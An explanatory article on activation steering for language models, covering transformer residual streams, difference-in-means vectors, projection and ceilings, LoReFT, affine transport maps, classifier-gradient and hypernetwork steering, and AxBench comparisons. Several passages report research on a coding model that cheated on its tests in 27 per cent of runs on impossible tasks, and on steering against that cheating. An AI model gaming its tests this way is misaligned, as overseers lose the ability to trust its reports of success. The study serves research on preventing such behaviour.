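# Steering model behaviour by learned transformations of internal activations: suppression, projection and their side effects

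## What does it mean to steer a model by changing its activations?

Activation steering, also called activation engineering or representation engineering, is a family of methods for changing what a neural network does while it runs. Between input and output, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering method alters some of these numbers partway through, and the rest of the computation uses the altered values. The weights, the parameters set during training, don't change. Researchers have used such methods to flip the sentiment of a sentence, make answers more truthful and stop a coding model from cheating on its tests. Most of the work concerns language models.

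The idea predates today's large models. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces it to experiments published in 2019 and 2022, which searched for a vector that would make an otherwise unchanged language model produce one chosen sentence word for word. The 2022 work coined the term "steering vector". It also tested a looser use that is now more common, steering towards a quality such as positive sentiment. The method was to subtract the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, multiply the result by a number (the steering strength) and add it inside the model. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. Steering the other way also flipped the sentiment, but it made the text repetitive. "The taste is excellent!" became "the taste is bitter and bitter" and then, at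 the highest strength, "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks in sequence. An attention block gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

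h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector h is the activation, or hidden state, for one token at one layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. An edit at a single layer can therefore affect everything computed after it, and attention can carry the edit to later tokens.

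Modern transformers normalise the vector before each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned factor and offset to each dimension. Some models, including Llama 2, use a simpler variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Without the learned factors, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13). The block receives the proportions between coordinates but not their overall size, so shrinking one coordinate can enlarge the others in the block's input.

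After the last layer comes the prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write it compactly as

p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where h is now the final activation of the most recent token. The matrix W, the "unembedding", converts the normalised vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which makes them probabilities. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A steering edit that only nudges these probabilities can still send the whole continuation somewhere else, because each new token becomes part of the next input.

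### Dimensions and directions

A dimension is one coordinate of the activation, such as the first number in the list. A direction is a unit vector in the same space, and usually mixes many dimensions. (Some papers call a coordinate of the hidden state a "neuron"; Ferrando and colleagues keep that word for the values just after a feed-forward block's non-linear function.)

In theory, the individual dimensions of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, 20 to 60 dimensions in a typical layer reached extreme values. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss,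 so it did not depend on those particular coordinates to function. The paper tentatively attributes these extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

This matters for any method that scales dimensions. If a feature lies in an arbitrary direction, each coordinate holds roughly 1/√d of its magnitude, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 3 per cent when d = 1,280. Turning down one dimension would then slightly weaken many features without coming close to removing any of them. The outlier dimensions suggest that this does not always hold.

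Methods that work on directions rest on a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which is that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives it as a formula:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is a constant, each v is the direction of some concept, and each α is how much of that concept the activation contains. If this is right, one can estimate the amount of a concept by projecting h onto its direction (computing the dot product v·h). One may also be able to change the concept by changing that number.

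Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false, because language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would rather have researchers test the claim for one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for example, the result depended on how the feature was defined. Linear classifiers reading the model's activations could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but they reached 99 per cent when asked to tell the current player's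 stones from the opponent's.

A second complication is superposition, the term Sawant and Krejčí (2026) use in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap, and editing along one will generally slightly change the features it overlaps with.

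### Finding a direction from examples

The usual way to find a direction is to compare two sets of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common setup: take a multiple-choice question, append the answer that displays the behaviour, and record the activation at a chosen layer; then do the same with the answer that does not. Over many questions, the difference-in-means vector is

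v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

For matched pairs, the difference between the means equals the average of the pairwise differences. Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional activations. Examples with the behaviour give (4, 5) and (6, 3), and examples without it give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the difference is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). Adding a positive multiple of this direction to the activations steers the model towards the behaviour, and adding a negative multiple steers it away.

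Little data is needed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used about 50 pairs per behaviour. It also cautions that authors use "difference of means" loosely, including for vectors from a single pair of prompts and for the principal component of the differences.

The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, had this problem when steering against reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success without doing the task. They computed one vector for passages of reasoning in which a coding model decided to cheat on its tests, and another for passages in which it declined to. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, so they pointed partly in the same direction, probably because both kinds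 of passage come at the point where the model is about to act. Meek and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other to cancel the shared part, but steering against cheating still pushed the model towards finishing up and submitting its work.

### The family of transformations

We can use a direction or a set of dimensions to change an activation in several ways. In each case, we apply a function T to the activation h and pass the result, h′ = T(h), to the later layers. The table shows the results of five such functions for the activation (3, 4) and, for comparison, (1, 1). The direction v is (0.8, 0.6) throughout.

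| Operation | Rule | (3, 4) becomes | (1, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to the first dimension | h + (2, 0) | (5, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Scale the first dimension by 0.25 | (0.25 h₁, h₂) | (0.75, 4) | (0.25, 1) |
| Project out v | h − (v·h)v | (−0.84, 1.12) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| Ceiling of 2 along v | h − max(0, v·h − 2)v | (0.76, 2.32) | (1, 1) |
| Floor of 6 along v | h + max(0, 6 − v·h)v | (3.96, 4.72) | (4.68, 3.76) |

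Addition is the oldest method of activation steering and still the most common. Scaling multiplies each dimension by its own factor, and factors between zero and one suppress. Unlike addition, scaling cannot introduce something that is absent, because a component of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes this about the related practice of amplifying a direction.

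Projecting v out of (3, 4) removes the vector's component along v. That component is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, so we subtract 4.8v, or (3.84, 2.88), which leaves (−0.84, 1.12). The result has no component along v, so a second projection would change nothing. Although projection removes only one direction, it has changed both coordinates and reversed the sign of the first. The vector's length has dropped from 5 to 1.4 because (3, 4) pointed almost the same way as v. Any later part of the network that used the first coordinate for an unrelated purpose now receives −0.84 instead of 3.

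A ceiling or floor is gentler because it leaves the activation alone while the component along v is within bounds and otherwise moves that component only to the boundary. Meek and colleagues put a ceiling on the cheating direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a floor to keep models from drifting out of their usual assistant persona in long conversations. They set it at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded across many role-playing and ordinary responses. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares addition with another variant, which changes the angle between h and the direction but keeps the length of h the same.

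Finally, T can be a trained function, either a small one, such as a low-rank edit with few parameters, or an entire network. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a separate learned policy chooses factors and offsets at every time step for features inside a robot controller whose weights stay fixed.

### Why people do it

Researchers steer models this way for both practical and scientific reasons. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 130 papers, reports that the methods need few examples, add almost no computation when the model runs, and can be switched on or off for each request. The scientific reason is that steering helps test whether a model uses the information in its activations. A classifier that can read a concept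 from the activations shows only that the information is there, while changing the activations and observing the output tests its use more directly. This test has a weakness, discussed in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026): quite different interventions can produce the same behaviour, so a vector that works need not recreate any activation the model naturally relies on.

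Prompting, by contrast, changes only the input, and the model computes its activations as usual. Steering can produce activations that no text would. Wehner and colleagues conclude from published comparisons that steering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, but a good prompt is hard to beat. The model that Meek and colleagues studied cheated in 27 per cent of runs on impossible coding tasks. Adding written principles against cheating to the prompt cut this to 2 per cent. Their best steering vectors cut it to zero, but with 60 runs per setting, the difference between 2 per cent and zero could easily be due to chance. They favour steering because prompts are fragile, and one contrary sentence in the user's message did undo most of the prompt's benefit. But they tested that sentence only on the prompted model, so it is unknown whether a steered model would have resisted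 it better.

Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, and the change affects every later input until someone restores the old weights. The distinction between fine-tuning and steering is not sharp, because some steering can also be done by editing weights. Projection is linear, so one can build it into the matrices that write to the residual stream by replacing each matrix W with W − vvᵀW. The edited model then never writes along v, and the projection can't be switched on or off at run time.

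### Fixed and context-dependent transformations

The last two columns of the table show which operations are fixed and which are context-dependent, a difference that matters a good deal for side effects. Adding (2, 0) is fixed because it moves both activations by the same amount, whether or not the unwanted behaviour is present. The other operations are context-dependent, at least in the minimal sense that the size of the change depends on the activation. Projection removes 4.8 units from (3, 4) and 1.4 from (1, 1). The ceiling changes (3, 4) and leaves (1, 1) as it was.

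Meek and colleagues sort published methods along these lines, from constant vectors, to corrections that grow with the current activation, to methods that intervene only when the activation strays from its normal region. Some methods add a gate, a number or mask that controls whether they intervene. In conditional activation steering, the gate checks the prompt once and, if it resembles a chosen condition, turns on a fixed vector for the whole response. *GAPS* (2026) gates each dimension separately at every step, and steers a dimension only when its current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one.

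## How are steering transformations learned from data?

The difference-in-means method subtracts one average activation from another to get a steering vector, without checking how that vector affects the model's output. More elaborate methods fit the transformation to data. Some adjust its parameters step by step until the steered model gives high probability to the desired text. Others solve for the map that makes one set of activations resemble another. All these methods leave the language model's weights frozen.

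### Overwriting a small subspace

*ReFT* (2024) introduced LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning) as a cheap substitute for fine-tuning. It edits an activation by the rule

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with r rows, each a unit vector at right angles to the others, and r is much smaller than the number of dimensions d. The rows span a small subspace, and Rh gives the activation's current coordinates in it. The replacement coordinates are Wh + b, where W is also an r by d matrix and b is a vector of r numbers. Rᵀ maps the difference between the new and current coordinates back into the full space, where it is added to h. Because RRᵀ is the identity, the resulting activation h′ satisfies Rh′ = Wh + b. The edit therefore replaces the activation's coordinates in the subspace and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

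With a single row, R = v = (0.8, 0.6), different choices of W and b reproduce several of the basic steering operations:

| W | b | Effect along v | (3, 4) becomes | (1, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Deletes the component (projection) | (−0.84, 1.12) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| R | 2 | Adds 2 | (4.6, 5.2) | (2.6, 2.2) |
| 0.25R | 0 | Shrinks the component to a quarter | (0.12, 1.84) | (0.16, 0.37) |
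| 0 | 2 | Sets the component to 2 | (0.76, 2.32) | (1.48, 1.36) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | Replaces the component with h₂ | (2.36, 3.52) | (0.68, 0.76) |

Setting W = R cancels the −Rh term and leaves h + Rᵀb, so the edit adds the same vector to every activation. In the last row, the new value comes from the second coordinate of h, so the edit copies information from elsewhere in the activation into the subspace. Training can produce any mixture of these, so one has to inspect W to tell whether a trained edit deletes information, moves it or only adds a fixed vector.

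LoReFT's formula comes from interpretability research. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on one input, overwrites part of an activation with its value from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If s is the activation from the second input, the edit is h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh). LoReFT learns the replacement values instead of taking them from a second input.

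The training signal is ordinary language modelling. Each example pairs a prompt x with a desired response y, and gradient descent adjusts R, W and b to minimise

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)

where p is the probability under the edited model. LoReFT edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and attention carries the effect into the response. At d = 4,096 and r = 4, one edit has 32,772 parameters. *ReFT* compared it with LoRA, a popular method that learns low-rank changes to the weight matrices. LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters and did better on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding, though not on arithmetic. A simpler variant, h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), trains faster and performs slightly worse. It has no −Rh term, so it adds to the subspace without first clearing it.

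### Full affine maps

LoReFT can change only r coordinates, whereas a full affine map, h′ = Wh + b with a d-by-d matrix W, can stretch, rotate or flatten any part of the space.

If every unwanted activation hᵢ has a wanted partner gᵢ, regression can fit the map. It chooses W and b to minimise

Σ ‖Whᵢ + b − gᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The λ term penalises large entries in W, which guards against overfitting. But as λ grows, W shrinks towards zero, and the map sends every activation towards the average of the wanted ones. Penalising the distance between W and the identity matrix instead avoids this, because a larger λ then brings the map closer to leaving activations unchanged.

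Often there are no pairs, just two sets of examples. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, looked for the affine map that moves the unwanted activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance, while making their statistics match those of the wanted ones. If only the means have to match, the answer is

h′ = h + (μ₂ − μ₁)

where μ₁ is the unwanted mean and μ₂ the wanted one. This is the difference-in-means vector at strength 1, so the oldest steering method is also the gentlest one that equalises the means. If the covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂ have to match as well, the solution becomes

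W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2), b = μ₂ − Wμ₁

In one dimension this reduces to h′ = μ₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(h − μ₁), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose the unwanted values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the wanted values have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. An activation of 3 is one standard deviation above the unwanted mean, so the map sends it to 5.5, one standard deviation above the wanted mean. Adding the difference in means would instead send it to 6.

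The same formula solves a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that difference-in-means steering implicitly assumes the two sets have equal covariances, and that the full map matters when they do not. *SAKE* (2025) uses the map to edit facts by transforming the last hidden state of a prompt's final token.

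Matching covariances as well as means reduced bias or toxicity further in two of three experiments by Singh and colleagues. The first used Llama 2 activations to predict people's professions from short biographies, and measured how far the classifier's hit rate differed between men and women. The average gap was 0.143 without steering, 0.139 after matching means and 0.085 after matching covariances too, while accuracy barely changed (78.6 per cent before, 78.3 after). In the second, which tested for dialect bias in classifying the sentiment of tweets, the two methods did about equally well. In the third, text generation with GPT-2, matching means cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 25 to 16 per cent, and matching both cut it to 9. But the text also became less natural, as its perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts it, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 after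 matching means and 30.7 after matching both. These figures don't show whether scaling up the plain vector would have produced the same trade-off.

Estimating full covariances takes a lot of computation. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) avoids this by treating the dimensions as independent, so that each gets its own scaling factor and offset. A strength between 0 and 1 sets how far each activation moves towards its mapped value. Fitting every layer separately causes a problem, because an edit at one layer changes the inputs to the next layer's map. One remedy is to fit the layers in order, recomputing the activations each time. LinEAS, described in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), instead trains the maps for all layers together to reduce the distance between the steered and desired activation distributions, summed over dimensions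 and layers.

Researchers have also changed the constraint or replaced the single affine map. *MidSteer* (2026) switches one concept to another by deriving the smallest affine change that makes the steered activations covary with the first concept as the original activations did with the second. Other methods divide each set of activations into clusters and transport the clusters of one set to those of the other. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) moves each activation along its own curved path, but does not change activations unlike those in the training data.

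### Following a classifier's gradient

Another way to make the direction depend on the activation is to take it from a nonlinear classifier. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, call their version K-Steering. They first record activations from responses in several styles and train a small network g, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to recognise the style. Both the language model and the classifier then stay fixed, and steering changes the activation by

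h′ = h − α∇L(h)

The loss L is the classifier's average score for the styles to avoid minus its average score for the styles to promote. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases L fastest, so subtracting it moves h towards the styles to promote. The steering strength is α. The same classifier works for every combination of styles.

If the classifier is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so following it adds a fixed vector to every activation. A nonlinear classifier can give different directions for different activations. Suppose the score for a wanted style is max(0, h₁ − 2) + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activation's coordinates. At (3, 4), the gradient is (1, 1), and adding it gives (4, 5). At (1, 1), small changes in h₁ don't affect the score, so the gradient is (0, 1) and adding it gives (1, 2).

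Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using six conversational tones and ten debating styles. For a single tone on OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised the probability that a separate classifier assigned to the target by 0.37, compared with 0.11 for difference-in-means vectors. For three tones at once, the gains were 0.09 and 0.04 respectively. K-Steering outperformed difference in means in nearly every comparison, but the classifier used for measurement had the same architecture as the one used for steering, which may have favoured K-Steering. Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the texts from the 15 cases with the widest gaps, and it agreed with the classifier in only 10.

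Repeating the gradient step several times improved the results when α was small, but the computation required grew in proportion to the number of steps. When α was large, the text soon became incoherent.

One method for removing a style computes the gradient v of the style's score and applies h′ = h − 2(v·h / v·v)v. The method is called projection removal, but the factor of 2 makes it a reflection, which reverses the component along v instead of deleting it. With v = (0.8, 0.6), the activation (3, 4) becomes (−4.68, −1.76). The reflection worked better than deleting a difference-in-means direction for 6 of the 10 debating styles, but for none of the 6 tones.

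### Generating a vector for each instruction

All the methods so far need new data for each new behaviour. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, train a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another network. It receives a steering instruction s, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", along with the user's prompt x, and produces a vector:

h′ = h + H(s, x)

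The hypernetwork H starts as a copy of the steered model with some of its later layers removed. In the best version, H also attends at every layer to the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so the same instruction can yield a different vector for each prompt. The training signal is again the probability of a desired response. Gradients pass through the frozen model and update only H.

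Sun and colleagues trained H on about 16,000 steering instructions, with 72 user prompts for each. Performance on instructions absent from training rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training instructions, so each equal gain needed several times more data. On Gemma-2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, giving H access to the activations raised the score on new instructions from 0.373 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 2.

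*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a smaller module, with 0.14 per cent as many parameters as the model it steers, LLaVA, which takes both images and text. The module computes an edit from the current activation and the activations of two opposed prompts, for example one saying that learning new skills is exciting and another saying that it is overwhelming. A learned gate sets the strength of the edit for each dimension. On prompt pairs that were not in its training data, the module scored 0.71 out of 1 for matching the intended slant, compared with 0.57 for difference in means.

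### Training promotion and suppression together

Raising the probability of text that contains a concept doesn't teach a vector how to suppress the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train one vector w for both, with a method called RePS (reference-free preference steering). Each training example has an instruction, an ordinary response y and a response yᶜ that works in the concept. The vector acts on activations in two ways:

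- to promote the concept, h′ = h + f·w, with a strength f drawn at random from a set of positive values
- to suppress it, h′ = h − (max(0, w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

The second rule is a one-sided projection. It removes a positive component along w and leaves a negative one unchanged, which is equivalent to setting a ceiling of zero along w.

Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives a response. RePS computes two margins:

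M₊ = β₊ℓ(yᶜ) − ℓ(y), under promotion

M₋ = β₋ℓ(y) − ℓ(yᶜ), under suppression

and minimises −log σ(M₊) − log σ(M₋), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer yᶜ under promotion and y under suppression. The weights β are at least 1, and grow when the unsteered model finds the response to be promoted much less likely than the alternative.

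The method is "reference-free" because, unlike the earlier preference method BiPO, it does not measure each probability relative to the unsteered model. BiPO's comparison tends to keep the steered model close to the unsteered one, which Wu, Yu and colleagues argue holds back unusual behaviour. For example, an unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, and steering has to make that likely.

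### How well do learned edits steer?

Most of these methods have scores on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built because earlier comparisons covered few methods at small scale. It has 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The steered model then answers ten general instructions, and a language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly. For methods with an adjustable strength, five of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to test it.

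In the original results, averaged over the four layers, prompting scored highest, at 0.894. LoReFT scored 0.741, LoRA 0.615, ReFT-r1 0.543, difference in means 0.239 and sparse-autoencoder features 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. ReFT-r1, the best new vector method, learns a single direction. During training, the steering strength depends on how much of the concept the activations already contain, but at test time ReFT-r1 adds a fixed multiple of the direction, as difference-in-means steering does.

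Later papers reuse the benchmark, which makes it possible to line the methods up. These scores are for Gemma-2-9B, with the concepts from layer 20:

| Method | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 1.091 | Sun and colleagues |
| Prompting | 1.075 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.934 | Sun and colleagues |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.892 | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
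| Vector trained on language modelling, varied strengths | 0.788 | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.191 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| Vector trained on language modelling, strength fixed at 1 | 0.024 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |

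The new concepts for HyperSteer are a separate set, on which prompting scored 1.091.

Two rows in the table use the same formula, h + αw, and the same kind of loss, yet one scores 0.788 and the other 0.024. The main difference is that Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the strength during training. So the original ranking reflected training recipes as well as types of transformation, and LoReFT's lead over a plain vector disappears once the vector is trained with a better recipe. The low score for sparse autoencoders is also partly due to how the features were selected. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result of 0.546 on the same concepts, from work that selected the features more carefully.

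On larger models, the more flexible edits did worse. When trained with the same language-modelling loss on Gemma-3-27B, a single vector scored 1.228, LoRA 0.974 and LoReFT 0.129. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search for training settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT. But a method that needs such a search for each model is less useful in practice.

AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept. Difference in means did best, averaging 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier trained to recognise the concept reached 0.940, but steering along its learned direction scored only 0.098. A direction that separates two sets of activations well may therefore still work poorly for steering.

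Prompting has kept its lead in most later comparisons. On Gemma-3-27B, it scored 1.547, against 1.269 for RePS. Bao and colleagues report an exception on Qwen2.5-32B, where their method scored 1.102 on 100 concepts, against 1.060 for prompting. They train the steering strength together with the direction, and add the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, their method scored 0.905, still below prompting.

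A high AxBench score doesn't mean that the model's other abilities are intact. In the same study, Qwen2.5-32B solved 97 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems without steering, 93 per cent with a steering prompt, 79 per cent with the vector applied to four prompt tokens, and 7 per cent with a vector applied to every token.

To test suppression, Wu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to invite the concept and rewarded answers that left it out. A prompt telling the model to avoid the concept again did best, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B. The RePS vector scored 1.031, and a vector trained only to promote the concept scored 0.940. On the smaller Gemma-2 models, RePS did slightly worse than the promotion-only vector, so training for suppression didn't help there. Training had used the one-sided projection, but the test suppressed concepts by adding negative multiples of the vector,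 so the scores don't show how well the projection works. The vectors held up better than prompts when users gave contradictory instructions.

AxBench concepts are mostly topics and kinds of wording, because they come from automatically written labels for sparse-autoencoder features. How well a method suppresses mentions of apple trees may be a poor predictor of how well it suppresses a habit such as cheating on tests, which has no fixed vocabulary.

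### What flexibility costs

More flexible transformations have more parameters to learn. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a vector has 4,096 parameters and a rank-4 LoReFT edit has about 33,000. A K-Steering classifier has about 1.1 million and a full affine map 16.8 million. HyperSteer trains most of a second language model on more than a million combinations of instruction and prompt. That much computation makes sense only when the result is used for many behaviours. Sun and colleagues found that HyperSteer's compute per behaviour fell as the number of training instructions grew.

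With too little data, a flexible map fits chance features of the sample. The problem is clearest in covariance matching, where the formula for W requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. The covariance matrix of 144 examples has at most 143 independent directions, so it has no inverse in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Singh and colleagues compressed Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions before fitting their map for the biographies. Treating the dimensions as independent also avoids the problem, but *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* acknowledges that even these simpler maps can be only as good as the samples used to fit them. When Siyakumar and colleagues tried that method on LLaVA, some runs produced invalid numbers or degenerate answers. HyperSteer's score also drops, from 1.091 to 0.934, on concepts outside its training set.

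A complicated map also has more parts that can go wrong when conditions change. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) raises this concern about quantization, the common practice of storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Quantization slightly shifts the activations, which in a clustered map can move the clusters, change which cluster an activation belongs to and alter the plan for transporting one cluster to another.

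The last drawback is that these methods are harder to interpret. Researchers can compare a fixed vector with other known directions or test it on many prompts, but K-Steering computes a new direction for every activation, and HyperSteer a new vector for every prompt. Sun and colleagues compared 2,500 generated vectors and found that those for the same concept were similar. But vectors for different concepts were also similar when the prompts shared a template, so part of each vector reflected the wording of the prompt.

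## What happens when dimensions are scaled toward zero?

Written as a formula, suppression is

h′ = m ⊙ h, with every factor mᵢ between 0 and 1

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A factor of 1 leaves a dimension alone, and a factor of 0 deletes it.

If every factor is either 0 or 1, m is a mask. Applying a mask twice gives the same result as applying it once, so a mask is a projection. Its kernel, the subspace it deletes, is spanned by the axes with a factor of 0, and its range is spanned by the axes with a factor of 1. The mask (0, 1) turns both (3, 4) and (−7, 4) into (0, 4), so the original vector can't be recovered from the result.

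Scaling a dimension by a fraction, unlike setting it to zero, is not a projection, because repeating the operation changes the result. Halving a value twice, for example, leaves a quarter of it. Dividing by the fraction restores the original value, so partial suppression loses no information apart from rounding. It still changes the model's output, because training fitted the later weights to activations at their original scale.

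### Why the choice of axes matters

Suppose a concept lies along the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), and an activation contains 5 units of it and nothing else, which makes the activation (4, 3). Zeroing the first dimension leaves (0, 3), whose component along v is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, or 36 per cent of the original. Zeroing also adds a component of 2.4 along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8), where the original activation had none. If a second concept lies along that direction, later layers receive a signal for it that the input did not produce.

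If a unit vector v represents a concept, the fraction of the concept that a mask removes is the sum of vᵢ² over the zeroed dimensions. When a concept is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, removing half of it means zeroing 2,048 dimensions, which also removes whatever else they encode. Projecting out v avoids zeroing whole dimensions, but it has its own side effects.

Masking coordinates makes more sense where individual coordinates have a role. Two candidates are the outlier dimensions that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream and the values inside a feed-forward block. The block's non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating those axes would change what the network computes.

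### Learning the factors

The best-known method for learning such factors is (IA)³, short for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for fine-tuning. It works inside the blocks. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. The match between query and key determines how much of the value the head passes on. (IA)³ learns one scaling vector for the keys, one for the values and one for the inner values of the feed-forward block. The last of these changes the block's output, in the notation of *SynMOE* (2026), to

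(l ⊙ γ(W₁x)) W₂

where γ is the non-linear function and l the learned vector. In attention, the match between a query q and a key k becomes the sum of lᵢqᵢkᵢ, so a factor of zero removes dimension i from the comparison.

All the factors start at 1, as *PEFT-Ref* (2023) notes, so the model is unchanged until training begins. They aren't restricted to values between 0 and 1, so training can suppress a dimension, amplify it or reverse its sign.

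The loss has three terms. The first is the usual language-modelling loss on the correct answer. The second, the unlikelihood loss, penalises −log(1 − p) for each token of a wrong answer, where p is the token's probability. The third compares the average log-probability per token of the correct answer with that of every option, so that short answers gain no advantage. With 20 to 70 training examples per task, (IA)³ was more accurate than fine-tuning the whole model, while changing up to 10,000 times fewer parameters. On T0-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, the number of parameters it trains is about 0.02 per cent of the model's total. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), it beat LoRA on this model, although LoRA had 16 times more trainable parameters. These accuracies were measured on the training task, so they are not evidence about side effects.

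(IA)³ scales values inside blocks, so a factor of zero removes part of what one block adds to the residual stream. Scaling a coordinate of the stream itself to zero deletes that coordinate from what all earlier blocks have added.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learned much coarser factors. Each of their activation scalars multiplies a whole vector:

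h′ = (1 + βα)h

Each layer, token position and site has its own α, where a site is an attention output, a feed-forward output or the residual stream. The steering strength is β, and flipping its sign should reverse the effect. The prompts set a correct answer against a wrong one. For example, the candidate answers to "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:" are Berlin and Paris.

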